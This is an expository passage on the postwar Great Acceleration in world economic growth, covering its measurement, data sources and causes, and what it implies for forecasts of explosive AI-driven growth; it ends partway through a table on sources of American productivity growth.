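# The Great Acceleration and forecasts of AI-driven economic growth

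## What the Great Acceleration is and how growth is measured

The Great Acceleration is the steep and roughly simultaneous rise, since about 1950, in measures of human activity and its effects on the Earth. World population, economic output and energy use all grew much faster after 1950 than before. So did the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, ocean acidity and the global fish catch. Many of these measures had been rising slowly since the Industrial Revolution, but the 1950s stand out because so many of them began to rise faster together. Future Earth's *The Great Acceleration*, a 2015 summary from an international research network on global change, describes this change as happening "over a single human lifetime".

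The term "Great Acceleration" comes from environmental history and Earth-system science, which studies the atmosphere, oceans, land and living things as one connected system. *The Anthropocene* (2007), by the Earth-system scientist Will Steffen, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the historian John McNeill, brought the two fields together. It dated the start of humanity's role as a geophysical force to about 1800, when industry began to burn fossil fuels in quantity, and applied the new term to the "remarkable explosion" of human activity after 1950.

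Economic historians study much of the same period, usually calling it the golden age or the postwar boom, and date it from the recovery after the Second World War to the recession of 1973–75. They end it there because they compare growth rates, and the world's growth rate dropped in the 1970s. Earth-system scientists track totals such as population, tonnage and land area. Most of those totals kept rising, so in their account the Great Acceleration continued after 1973.

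### Output, output per person and the frontier

Gross world product (GWP) is the total output of the world economy in a year, adjusted for inflation. It counts both goods and services at their prices, so it includes haircuts as well as smartphones. The money buyers spend becomes someone's income, so GWP also equals world population multiplied by average income. World output could therefore double just because the population doubled, without anyone getting richer, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a post for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy.

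The growth rate of total output is approximately the sum of the growth rates of population and average income. If population grows 1% in a year and average income grows 2%, total output grows by very nearly 3%, which is also Davidson's round figure for the annual growth of world output since 1900.

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), the long report behind the post, explains that economists who forecast world output often split its growth into three parts. The first is population growth. The second is frontier growth, the growth of output per person in the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes, usually the United States. The third is catch-up growth, in which poorer economies grow faster by adopting methods already in use at the frontier, since copying a technology takes less time than inventing it.

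Frontier growth in income is much steadier than catch-up growth. Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (November 2026), calls growth at the American frontier "shockingly steady", at about 2% a year per person for 150 years. Running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web all arrived in that time without visibly changing the growth rate. The only visible departure from the trend is the Great Depression. Catch-up growth comes in bursts, and some countries never experience it. Around 1900 Japan and South Korea were about as poor as sub-Saharan Africa is now, and both have since come close to American incomes. Argentina was among the richest countries at that time and has been falling behind the frontier ever since.

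This matters when treating the postwar decades as a precedent, because world growth can speed up without any change at the frontier if more countries are copying at once. Davidson reports that catch-up growth raised the growth rate of GWP between 1900 and 1960. Catch-up growth also slows as countries reach the frontier and have nobody left to copy. A forecast that AI will bring very fast growth to the United States is a claim about the frontier, where the long-run growth rate has stayed close to 2% for a century and a half.

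Total output and output per person are easy to mix up, even for specialists. Halperin says world GDP now doubles about every 35 years, which implies 2% annual growth, but 2% is the growth rate of output per person in the most advanced economies. Davidson puts growth of the whole world economy at 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years.

### Doubling times

The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year, and the doubling time is the number of years it takes to double at that rate. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time. At 2% this correctly gives 35 years. At 30% it gives 2.3 years, which is a little too short, so the table below uses the exact formula (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of one plus the growth rate).

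| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | An economy of 100 after 20 years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 149 | US output per person, past 150 years |
| 3% | 23 years | 181 | World output since 1900 |
| 4.9% | 14.5 years | 260 | World output, 1950 to 1973 |
| 15.4% | 4.8 years | about 1,750 | US output in 2030, in an extreme AI scenario |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 19,000 | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth |

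The right-hand column mixes historical figures with hypothetical ones. The 15.4% is a hypothetical result, not a prediction. It comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic. The paper models the US economy under three sets of assumptions about AI, to which it assigns no probabilities. In the most extreme set, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US output grows 15.4% that year.

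The 15.4% figure is also a logarithmic change, which means it treats growth as compounding continuously instead of once a year. At that rate output doubles in 4.5 years, the figure given in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the same work. The table's 4.8 years assumes that the 15.4% compounds once a year, as most people would read it. At 2% growth, output doubles in about 35 years under either convention, and the difference of a few months rarely matters. The gap becomes noticeable at double-digit rates. A logarithmic change of 15.4%, for example, is an ordinary rise of about 16.6%.

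A more common mistake is to confuse a yearly rate with a total gain. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts several forecasts into yearly rates to compare them. One of them is a 7% gain from AI over ten years, which adds 0.68 percentage points to a yearly growth rate of about 2%. If the 7% were a yearly rate, growth would be faster than in the postwar boom. In that scenario, growth returns to its old pace after the decade.

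### Three things that "acceleration" can mean

In the loosest sense, a quantity accelerates when it grows by more each year than it did the year before. An economy of 100 that grows 5% in a year adds 5. If decades later it has reached 300 and grows 3% in a year, it adds 9. The economy has accelerated in this loose sense, but an economist would call it a slowdown because the growth rate has fallen.

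Neither is mistaken. If every unit of output used the same coal and the same land, the slower-growing economy of 300 would do more new damage each year than the faster-growing economy of 100 did, so it makes sense for Earth-system scientists to watch for larger additions. But this is a weak sense of "acceleration", because a constant percentage of a growing economy is a larger addition every year. On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, steady 2% growth makes a curve that bends upward more and more sharply, and a reader can easily see a dramatic turning point that is not there. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the same growth makes a straight line.

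Economists generally use "acceleration" more strictly, to mean that the growth rate itself has risen. World output accelerated in this sense after 1950, when growth rose to the 4.9% a year shown in the table. A higher rate may persist, or it may fall back, as it did after 1973.

The most ambitious claim is that the growth rate itself keeps rising, for example from 3% to 6% and then to 12%. Davidson calls this super-exponential growth. World output seems to have grown roughly this way over the past 10,000 years, although the data for early periods are poor. People extend this pattern when they use economic history to forecast an economic explosion. Larger additions to output do not support that forecast, and a single jump in the growth rate supports it only a little.

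Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, while hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises as the quantity gets larger. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes hyperbolic economic growth as a feedback loop with increasing returns, in which more output allows more inputs, and those inputs raise output more than proportionally. In the simplest case, the growth rate doubles every time output doubles. The two economies in the table both start at 100 with 2% growth.

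| Output | Exponential: growth rate | Exponential: years to next doubling | Hyperbolic: growth rate | Hyperbolic: years to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 35 | 2% | 25 |
| 200 | 2% | 35 | 4% | 12.5 |
| 400 | 2% | 35 | 8% | 6.3 |
| 800 | 2% | 35 | 16% | 3.1 |
| 1,600 | 2% | 35 | 32% | 1.6 |

The exponential economy doubles every 35 years. The hyperbolic economy first doubles in 25 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take no more than 50 years. After 50 years, the exponential economy stands at about 270, while the formula for the hyperbolic one has reached infinity. No real economy can do that, so a hyperbolic curve must stop describing the world before then. Davidson lists the infinity among the objections to models of this kind. It is harder to judge how seriously to take the curve before it breaks down.

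Hyperbolic growth is only one way for a growth rate to keep rising. One scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* has the growth rate rising by equal steps each year, from about 2% in 2026 to 18% in 2045. Unlike hyperbolic growth, this formula never gives infinite output at a finite date.

### What forecasters mean by explosive growth

In writing about AI, "explosive growth" usually means GWP growth above 30% a year. This threshold comes from Davidson and is appealing because it is ten times the 3% growth rate of the past century, so ten years of ordinary progress would take one year. Davidson gives the example of electricity, which spread through British and American factories and homes from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, this would have taken seven years.

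Erdil and Besiroglu tighten the definition by requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Suppose a disaster cuts world output from 100 to 60, and output recovers to 85 the next year. That is 42% growth in a year, but the world is still poorer than before the disaster. Their rule excludes this case because output would have to exceed 130.

Other authors set the bar lower. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world growth to about 20–30% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, treats 30% as the "strict bar". In Epoch's simulation, growth can pass 20% well before it passes 30%, so the choice of threshold changes the date of the supposed explosion. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*,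 apply the word "explosive" to a scenario in which output per person grows 4.1% a year in 2100. That is slightly more than double the rate their climate-economy model gives without AI, and it would be remarkable for a frontier economy like the United States. At that rate, output per person would still take 17 years to double, compared with two and a half years at Davidson's threshold.

The world economy grew 4.9% a year in the postwar decades, far short of explosive growth as it is usually defined. That is about a sixth of Davidson's 30% threshold and a third of the rate in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Davidson calls 30% growth "wholly unprecedented" and counts the lack of precedent as evidence against it happening.

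Forecasters use the postwar boom as a yardstick for AI-driven growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists what would happen to the United States if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, and Karger and colleagues pointed to American growth after the Second World War as a historical parallel. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of growth of 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. Most of the current argument about AI and growth falls between these two forecasts, with the postwar boom at the bottom of the range. That leaves open what we can learn from a period of roughly 5% growth about forecasts of 15% or 30%.

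## 1950 to 1973: how fast the world economy grew

The figure of 4.9% a year comes from the British economic historian Angus Maddison, who spent decades estimating countries' output in years when few kept national accounts. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), he calculated average world growth rates for four modern periods.

| Period | World output, % a year | Population, % a year | Output per person, % a year |
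|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90 | 1.93 | 2.92 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05 | 1.62 | 1.41 |

World output tripled between 1950 and 1973. About two-fifths of the increase came from population growth and about three-fifths from higher output per person. Output grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster than in 1913–50, with population accounting for about one point of the difference and output per person about two. Two world wars and the Great Depression make 1913–50 a low baseline, but output and output per person also grew more than twice as fast as in the peaceful decades before 1913. After 1973, growth in output per person halved while population growth fell only slightly, so more than half of output growth in 1973–2001 came from population growth.

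The Maddison Project, an international group of scholars, has continued Maddison's series since his death in 2010. The current release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. It uses the same method as the 2020 release, which Bolt and van Zanden describe in a chapter for the OECD. The chapter puts world output per person at $3,351 in 1950 and $5,952 in 1970, in 2011 prices. That is growth of 2.9% a year, close to Maddison's older rate. With population growing at 1.9%, total output still grew by about 4.9% a year.

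### Japan, Germany, Italy and the United States

The boom reached every region in Maddison's tables. Output per person grew faster in 1950–73 than in either earlier period in Western Europe, Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union, Latin America, Africa and Asia. But how much growth sped up varied widely between countries.

| Output per person, % a year | 1870–1913 | 1913–1950 | 1950–1973 | 1973–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
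| United States | 1.82 | 1.61 | 2.45 | 1.86 |
| Germany (east and west) | 1.61 | 0.17 | 5.02 | 1.60 |
| Italy | 1.26 | 0.85 | 4.95 | 2.10 |
| Japan | 1.48 | 0.88 | 8.06 | 2.14 |
| India | 0.54 | −0.22 | 1.40 | 3.01 |
| Africa | 0.57 | 0.92 | 2.00 | 0.19 |

From 1950 to 1973, total output grew 9.3% a year in Japan, 5.7% in Germany, 5.6% in Italy and 3.9% in the United States. Maddison counts the two German states as one country throughout, so the German figures include East Germany as well as the West German "economic miracle". In Bolt and van Zanden's series, German output per person rose 7.1% a year in the 1950s, when the country was still recovering from the war, and 3.5% a year in the 1960s. Italy's rose a little over 5% a year in both decades.

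Growth changed much less at the frontier, in the United States. Annual growth in output per person there rose by 0.8 percentage points between 1913–50 and 1950–73, compared with two points for the world and seven for Japan. Total American output grew no faster in 1950–73 than in 1870–1913, when it grew 3.94% a year, because immigration and large families made the population grow faster in the earlier period. Growth in output per hour, which leaves out changes in how many people work and for how long, was steadier still. In Maddison's *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy*, American output per hour grows 2.5% a year in 1913–50 and 2.8% in 1950–73, compared with 7.75% for Japan in the later period.

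The United States, the frontier economy, still did well in the boom years. Its output per person grew 2.45% a year, which left the average American about 11% better off in 1973 than steady 2% growth would have. Japan gained much more, with output per person rising almost sixfold over the same 23 years.

Most of the acceleration took place in countries that were behind the frontier. Excluding the United States, Maddison's world totals grew 1.5% a year in 1913–50 and 5.2% a year in 1950–73, while American growth rose from 2.8% to 3.9%. The United States produced more than a quarter of world output in 1950, so its extra percentage point of growth also mattered to the total.

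### The growth miracles of Japan, South Korea and China

Three Asian economies have had the most famous periods of fast growth since 1950, each at a different time. All figures in the table are from Maddison.

| Country | Period | Output, % a year | Output per person, % a year | US output per person in the same years, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| South Korea | 1952–1978 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
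| China | 1978–2003 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 1.9 |

Japan's output per person was about a fifth of the American level in 1950 and more than two-thirds of it by 1973. It grew fastest in the 1960s, at 9.3% a year by Bolt and van Zanden's figures. Growth then slowed to 3.3% in the 1970s and about 1% in the 1990s. Broadberry and Fukao, in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, observe that Japan caught up with Western Europe but stalled before it reached the American level. Western Europe also stalled, at about 70% of the American level.

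South Korea slowed down much less. Its output per person still grew 5.6% a year from 1978 to 2003, and Broadberry and Fukao find that it had reached Japan's level by 2010. China started catching up last, and from furthest behind. Its output per person was around 5% of the American level for the first three decades of communist rule, but had passed 25% by 2010.

China is also the case where the choice of source matters most. According to official statistics, its total output grew 7.6% a year from 1960 to 2019. *On the measurement of growth over the long run* (Guthmann 2025), which tries to measure growth consistently across 57 countries, puts the rate at 5.6% for the same years. The Maddison Project now uses a reconstruction by the economist Harry Wu, which also shows slower growth than the official series. With Wu's figures, Chinese output per person rose about 4.6% a year from 1980 to 2000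 and 7.4% a year in the following decade, its fastest. China grew far faster than the frontier on any of these estimates, but its measured growth rate can differ by a point or two depending on the source.

Even Japan's economy, the fastest-growing of the three, doubled only about every eight years at the height of its boom, a growth rate less than a third of Davidson's 30% threshold.

### How economists build the series

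Economists reconstructed world output for 1950 later, from national series. They first estimate each country's annual growth in output, after removing inflation. Then they compare what the same basket of goods cost in different countries in a benchmark year. This gives each country a purchasing-power parity, the amount of its own currency that buys what one dollar buys in the United States. Dividing a country's output in the benchmark year by its parity converts it into "international dollars". Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2024), a guide from a research site that republishes the Maddison figures, defines these as a hypothetical currency with the same purchasing power everywhere. Finally, economists use each country's growth rates to extend its benchmark level to earlier and later years, and add up the countries.

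Converting output at market exchange rates makes poor countries look poorer than they are, because exchange rates mostly reflect the prices of goods that cross borders, and haircuts, rents and bus fares are much cheaper in poor countries.

The choice of benchmark year changes how much each country counts in the world total, but normally not the country's own growth rate. If prices in the benchmark year make China look poorer, its fast growth gets less weight and world growth comes out lower. According to Bolt and van Zanden, China's GDP for 2011 is 23% lower at 2011 prices than at 1990 prices.

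*Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) tests three approaches against independent comparisons of income between pairs of countries before 1940. Maddison's 1990 benchmark accounted for about 65% of the variation in those comparisons, while a 2011 benchmark and a method that strings together every price survey since 1950 each accounted for about 57%. The 2011 prices also made Iraq the richest country in the world in 1820, because an oil price near its peak had inflated the level from which the series runs backwards. Bolt and van Zanden therefore kept the 1990 benchmark for the current release and used the 2011 one only for recent decades. They adjust growth rates between 1990 and 2011 so that the two levels join up, as Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains, so the choice of benchmark does change the growth rates in those two decades.

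The price data are patchy. Maddison had price surveys or something equivalent for 43 countries, which produced almost 80% of world output. For the other 113 he used an academic database and rougher estimates, some of them based on the living costs of expatriates and diplomats. Bolt and van Zanden grade the output data from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (guesswork from proxies). For 1920, sub-Saharan Africa gets a 4 and most other regions get a 3. For 1950, every region gets a 1, although they say African figures stay comparatively weak for decades after that.

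The boom starts in 1950, the same year the data switch from historians' reconstructions to official statistics, so part of the jump in growth could come from the change of source.

### How a change of base year changes growth

Within one country, the choice of base year for prices can change the measured growth rate a good deal. Suppose an economy produces 100 sacks of grain and 10 radios, and thirty years later it produces 150 sacks and 50 radios. A sack costs $1 in both years, while the price of a radio falls from $10 to $2. At the first year's prices, output rises from $200 to $650, or 4.0% a year. At the last year's prices, it rises from $120 to $250, or 2.5% a year. Growth is higher at the first year's prices because radios, whose output grew faster, were more expensive then and so count for more.

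Guthmann works through a fuller version, a model economy in which productivity grows 1% a year in farming and 5% in manufacturing. Valuing everything at starting prices gives growth of 4.85% a year over 30 periods. Moving the base year forward every ten periods and valuing each decade at its closing prices gives 3.86%. Many developing countries use a method of this second kind. A chained index, which compares each year with the next at the prices of both, falls in between at 4.12%. (The same averaging of early and late prices would give about 3.2% for the grain and radios.)

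Guthmann then assumes that manufactured goods improve in quality by 1% a year. A statistical office that adjusts for quality, as the American one does, would report growth of 4.49%, while one that does not would report 4.12%. Historical series mostly miss quality improvements and so understate growth.

Incomplete data distort measured growth in a similar way. In another of Guthmann's exercises, the statistical office covers only half of all manufacturing for the first 15 periods and 90% afterwards. Measured growth is nearly 30% too low in the first half and only 4% too low in the second, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from better coverage.

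Guthmann thinks the Maddison data exaggerate the postwar acceleration because they join historians' figures from before the war to official figures from after it, and official methods tend to produce higher growth rates. For example, official American accounts show output growing 3.61% a year from 1929 to 1957, while the economist John Kendrick, using historians' methods in 1961, got 2.95%. Guthmann corrects for this by comparing British series in the years where they overlap, scaling the later ones down to match, and then tying 56 other countries to Britain.

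| World output per person, % a year | Maddison Project, 2020 release | Guthmann |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1950 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1950–1970 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 1990–2010 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

By these figures, the increase in growth after 1950 is about a quarter smaller, at 1.4 percentage points instead of 1.9. Guthmann's correction assumes that the gap between two methods in the years they overlap stays the same in later decades, but the gap could well have changed as computers and services became a larger part of the economy. The postwar acceleration is large enough to remain after the correction. The revival after 1990 is less certain, since the two series differ on it by almost a full percentage point. Broadberry and Fukao advise reading such figures as broad trends and distrusting the second decimal place.

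### When growth peaked

World population grew fastest in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year by United Nations estimates. The economic historian Brad DeLong estimates that the rate rose from 0.9% a year in 1900–1950 to 1.9% in 1950–75, then fell for the first time, to 1.6% in 1975–2000.

World output grew fastest in the 1960s, at about 5% a year, with output per person rising 3.1% a year. The usual measure of growth per person weights each country by the size of its economy, so in 1960 an American counted for about seventeen times as much as a Chinese person. Bolt and van Zanden also calculate growth with countries weighted by population, which comes closer to what the average person experienced.

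| Growth of output per person, % a year | Weighted by size of economy | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2.73 | 3.00 |
| 1960s | 3.10 | 3.53 |
| 1970s | 1.97 | 2.48 |
| 1980s | 1.29 | 2.10 |
| 1990s | 1.89 | 2.42 |
| 2000s | 2.89 | 4.19 |

When countries are weighted by population, the fastest decade of growth on record is the 2000s, when China and India were both growing quickly. Bolt and van Zanden find this closer to economic theory, in which more people have more ideas and growth should keep rising as population does. But it is little evidence of whether the frontier was speeding up, since American output per person grew only about 0.7% a year in the 2000s by their figures. The 2000s also fall in the period where they adjust growth rates to join the two price benchmarks, so the decade's exact rate is somewhat uncertain.

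### Growth since 1973

The slowdown of the 1970s never fully reversed, though growth now comes less from population and more from output per person. The World Bank estimates that world output, in 2021 prices, rose from $133 trillion in 2015 to about $180 trillion in 2025, or 3.1% a year, almost exactly Maddison's rate for 1973–2001. Our World in Data (2025) reports that output per person has grown about 2% a year for three decades, interrupted only by the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the pandemic of 2020. Population growth accounts for the remaining 1% or so, half its rate in the boom years.

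By contrast, the World Bank announced in May 2026 that the world is developing at its slowest pace in 75 years. The claim is about broader development rather than output. In *Tracking Progress in Global Development*, Mahler and Wadhwa (2026) examine six measures with data going back to 1950: life expectancy, years of schooling, women's political empowerment, poverty, electricity supply, and the carbon intensity of the economy (emissions per unit of output).

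The World Bank gives each country a speed score to compare progress on different measures. The score is based on how long countries have typically taken, over the past 75 years, to make the same improvement from the same starting point. If countries usually need ten years to cut poverty from 20% to 15% of the population, a country that does it in five scores 2, and one that takes 20 years scores one half. The Bank calculates the scores over five-year spans and averages them across all countries. *The Atlas of Global Development 2026 shows the world at a critical moment* gives the example of Türkiye, where the share of women in the labour force rose from 34% to nearly 42% between 2015 and 2024. Countries have usually needed 36 years for that, so Türkiye moved at about four times the normal speed.

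The score compares countries at the same stage, so the slowdown is not simply a matter of rich countries running out of room to improve. A country with a life expectancy of 80 is compared only with how others progressed once they had reached 80. Mahler and Wadhwa estimate that without the past decade's slowdown, 150 million fewer people would be in extreme poverty, out of about 800 million today. They also checked 20 other indicators and found progress speeding up in only three, all related to university enrolment, mobile phones or the internet.

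National income per person can be among the indicators at their slowest on record even while world output per person grows at a steady 2%, because the two figures weight countries differently. The Bank's average counts a small poor country as much as India, while world output per person gives most weight to the largest economies. Strong growth in a few big economies can therefore keep the world figure steady while most countries grow more slowly than their predecessors did.

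## Why the postwar boom happened and why it ended

Most economic explanations of the boom start from growth accounting. This method divides a country's growth into a part that comes from more labour, a part that comes from more capital (machines, buildings and vehicles) and a remainder called total factor productivity, or TFP. The American economist Robert Solow gave it its standard form in 1957, starting from an equation for output:

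Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is 0.35, 1% more capital raises output by 0.35%. Nobody can observe α directly, so economists use the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, usually between 0.3 and 0.4. This is reasonable if markets pay capital roughly what it adds to output. Divided through by hours of work, the equation gives a simple sum for growth rates:

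growth of output per hour = α × growth of capital per hour + growth of TFP

Japan's total output grew 9.3% a year from 1950 to 1973. Maddison calculated in 1987 that output per hour grew 7.8% a year, so hours worked must have grown about 1.5% a year, which is labour's contribution. Capital contributed 2.0 points, which means that capital per hour grew nearly 7% a year if α was 0.3. The remaining 5.8 points, more than three-fifths of Japan's growth, came from TFP.

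TFP includes new technology, but also better management, fuller use of factories and any errors in the data. Solow found that it accounted for seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949, and interpreted it as technical change. Ten years after Solow's paper, Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches adjusted their measures of American capital and labour for improvements in quality, which cut estimated TFP growth for 1945–65 from 1.6% a year to 0.1%.

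Maddison tried to divide the remainder further. The table regroups those estimates, which Crafts (2008), in *Solow and Growth Accounting*, reproduces.

| Source of growth in output per hour, 1950–73 (points a year) | France | Germany | Japan | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour | 1.10 | 1.64 | 2.02 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Better equipment and more schooling | 0.91 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
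| Idle factories and underused workers back in full use | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Catch-up with American methods | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Workers moving to more productive sectors | 0.46 | 0.36 | 1.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Foreign trade | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Larger scale and other | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Unexplained | 1.81 | 1.63 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
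| Total | 5.12 | 5.96 | 7.82 | 3.18 | 2.50 |

Maddison admitted that this exercise was rather speculative, and more than a third of French growth remains unexplained. Among later researchers, Stephen Broadberry would attribute considerably more of the growth to workers changing sectors, and Harald Badinger would attribute more to trade. The table is still a useful starting point because it puts the main explanations on one scale.

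### Reconstruction

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy saw the boom as a return to the path that growth had followed before the wars, made possible by a workforce whose skills had survived the destruction. The early years fit this explanation well. Temin (1997), in *The Golden Age of European growth*, reviewed three collections of essays on the period and found general agreement that fast growth began with reconstruction, but much less agreement on why it continued after the rebuilding or why it stopped.

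West Germany is the best case for the argument that reconstruction helped drive the postwar boom. Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008), in *Understanding West German economic growth in the 1950s*, found that the shock of the war and its aftermath mattered more to growth than catch-up or the move out of farming. They estimated the country's TFP growth in 1950–60 at 5.39% a year. Crafts (2018), in *The Golden Age of European Economic Growth*, infers from their discussion that reconstruction may account for as much as 3.5 points of that. Even if the effect had ended in 1960, a contribution of 3.5 points would average 1.5 points a year over 1950–73, nearly three times what Maddison allowed for idle factories and underused workers.

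The economic historian Tamás Vonyó found that German manufacturing came through the war "remarkably intact" and with more capacity than before, according to Bocconi University's description of his research. Millions of refugees from further east also enlarged the workforce. West Germany had the machines and workers but used them badly. Its reconstruction was therefore largely a matter of combining them properly rather than replacing bombed factories, and output could rise very quickly once this happened.

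Vonyó (2008), in *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth*, used data that follow each country over time, whereas earlier work had mostly compared countries at a single point. Reconstruction explained most of the growth of the core industrial countries in both the 1950s and the 1960s, and the golden age ended when it was complete. A growing labour force also helped a good deal. In the poorer countries at the edge of Western Europe, the main cause of growth was the modernisation of the economy's structure.

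Reconstruction alone does not explain the boom. Portugal was neutral in the Second World War, yet its output per hour grew 6.5% a year from 1950 to 1973, faster than West Germany's. In Sweden and Switzerland, also neutral, it grew 4.0% and 3.5% a year, well above the American rate. *Western Europe's Growth Prospects* (Crafts 2012), a survey of the continent's growth record, cites statistical tests in which the boom was clearly more than a return to the pre-1914 trend.

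### Catching up with the United States

In 1950 an hour of work in Western Europe produced 38% as much as an hour of work in America. By 1973 the figure was 63%. European firms were adopting mass-production methods that American firms already used, and the poorer a country was in 1950, the more it had left to adopt. Greece, the poorest of the 16 countries in Crafts's survey, grew fastest, at 6.2% a year per person, while Switzerland, the richest, grew 3.1%.

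But starting behind did not guarantee fast growth. Ireland and Italy had almost the same output per person in 1950. Italy's then grew 5.0% a year and Ireland's 3.0%, so by 1973 Italy's was about 55% higher. Britain also fell behind Denmark and Sweden, which had started level with it. The economist Moses Abramovitz argued in 1986 that, besides a gap, catch-up needs "social capability", meaning institutions and incentives that help firms absorb new methods, and "technological congruence", meaning that the leader's technology is profitable in the follower's conditions. Ireland kept out foreign competition until 1960, and Crafts blames British weakness on poor corporate governance, bad industrial relations and a lack of competition.

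Crafts and Toniolo, in *Post-war Growth*, treat catch-up as central to the golden age for the same reason, but reject the simplest theory of it, in which a country with little capital earns a high return on each new machine, so investment flows in and the gap closes by itself. Their later survey, *European Economic Growth, 1950-2005*, stresses incentives instead.

Catch-up is hard to measure separately from reconstruction because countries ruined by the war were also far behind the United States. Both explanations therefore predict that these countries would grow quickly. This is probably one reason capable researchers using similar data weight the two so differently.

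### Workers leaving farms

Moving workers between sectors can raise output without any new technology. Suppose 40 of a country's 100 workers are on farms, producing 1 unit each, and 60 are in factories, producing 3 each. Total output is 220. If 20 farm workers move to factories and nothing else changes, output rises to 260, a gain of 18%. Spread over the 23 years of the boom, that is about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year.

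Temin (2002), in *The Golden Age of European growth reconsidered*, argues that Western Europe had an unusually large surplus of farm workers in 1945. Thirty years of war and depression had delayed industrialisation, leaving these countries with too many people on farms for their level of income. Temin uses this surplus to explain how fast Europe grew, why some countries grew faster than others, and why the boom ended as the surplus ran out.

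Maddison's estimates of how much workers moving from farming to industry added to growth range from slightly below zero in the Netherlands to 1.2 percentage points a year in Japan. The effect was small in countries where most workers had already moved into industry. Eichengreen and Ritschl give it a smaller role than the war shock in West Germany, while Vonyó gives it the leading role in the poorer countries. The two findings are compatible because the poorer countries started with more farm workers.

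### Investment, wages and trade

Extra capital accounted for between 1.2 and 3.6 percentage points of yearly growth in labour productivity across 16 Western European countries in the 1960s, but total factor productivity (TFP) contributed more in 11 of them. The Soviet Union shows the danger of relying on investment alone. Capital supplied 2.6 of its 4.0 points of growth in 1950–70 and still supplied 2.0 points in 1970–85, but in the later period TFP was falling and labour productivity grew only 1.6% a year. South Korea also relied mainly on capital, which provided 2.8 of its 5.1 points in 1960–90, but its TFP rose too.

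The economic historian Barry Eichengreen attributes the high investment of European firms to a bargain between workers and employers. If workers hold back on wages, their employer may pay out the extra profit to shareholders instead of building a new plant. If the employer builds the plant, the union may then demand higher wages and take the return. Both sides do better if they cooperate, but each has to trust the other to do so. In Northern Europe, coordinated wage bargaining and "social contracts" created enough trust for unions to limit their wage claims and firms to invest heavily. Britain and Ireland never reached such a bargain, and both grew slowly.

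The evidence for this is weaker than for catch-up. The test Crafts cites in its favour comes from a master's dissertation, and two slow-growing countries could have been slow for other reasons. Eichengreen himself, working with Ritschl, found little support for the related idea that defeat had shaken up West Germany's institutions in ways that favoured growth.

The contribution of trade is better measured. The European Payments Union, which grew out of the conditions attached to American Marshall Plan aid, let European countries trade with each other again, and the European Economic Community followed in 1957. By one estimate, membership had raised incomes in the Community's six founding countries by about 8% by 1970. Badinger estimates that lower trade barriers of all kinds raised European incomes by nearly 20% by the mid-1970s. That is about 0.7 percentage points a year over 25 years, less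 than a fifth of Western Europe's growth per person. In Spain, a broad reform in 1959 that cut trade barriers and reduced exchange-rate distortions raised growth by about a percentage point a year for the next decade and a half.

### The American boom

Most of these explanations do not apply to the United States. The war left its factories undamaged, and it had no richer country to copy. American productivity growth still rose by half, according to the long-run figures in Crafts's 2008 paper.

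| United States, % a year | From TFP | From education | From more capital | Total growth of output per unit of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1905 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1905–1927 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1929–1948 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 1948–1966 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 1966–1989 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1990–2003 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

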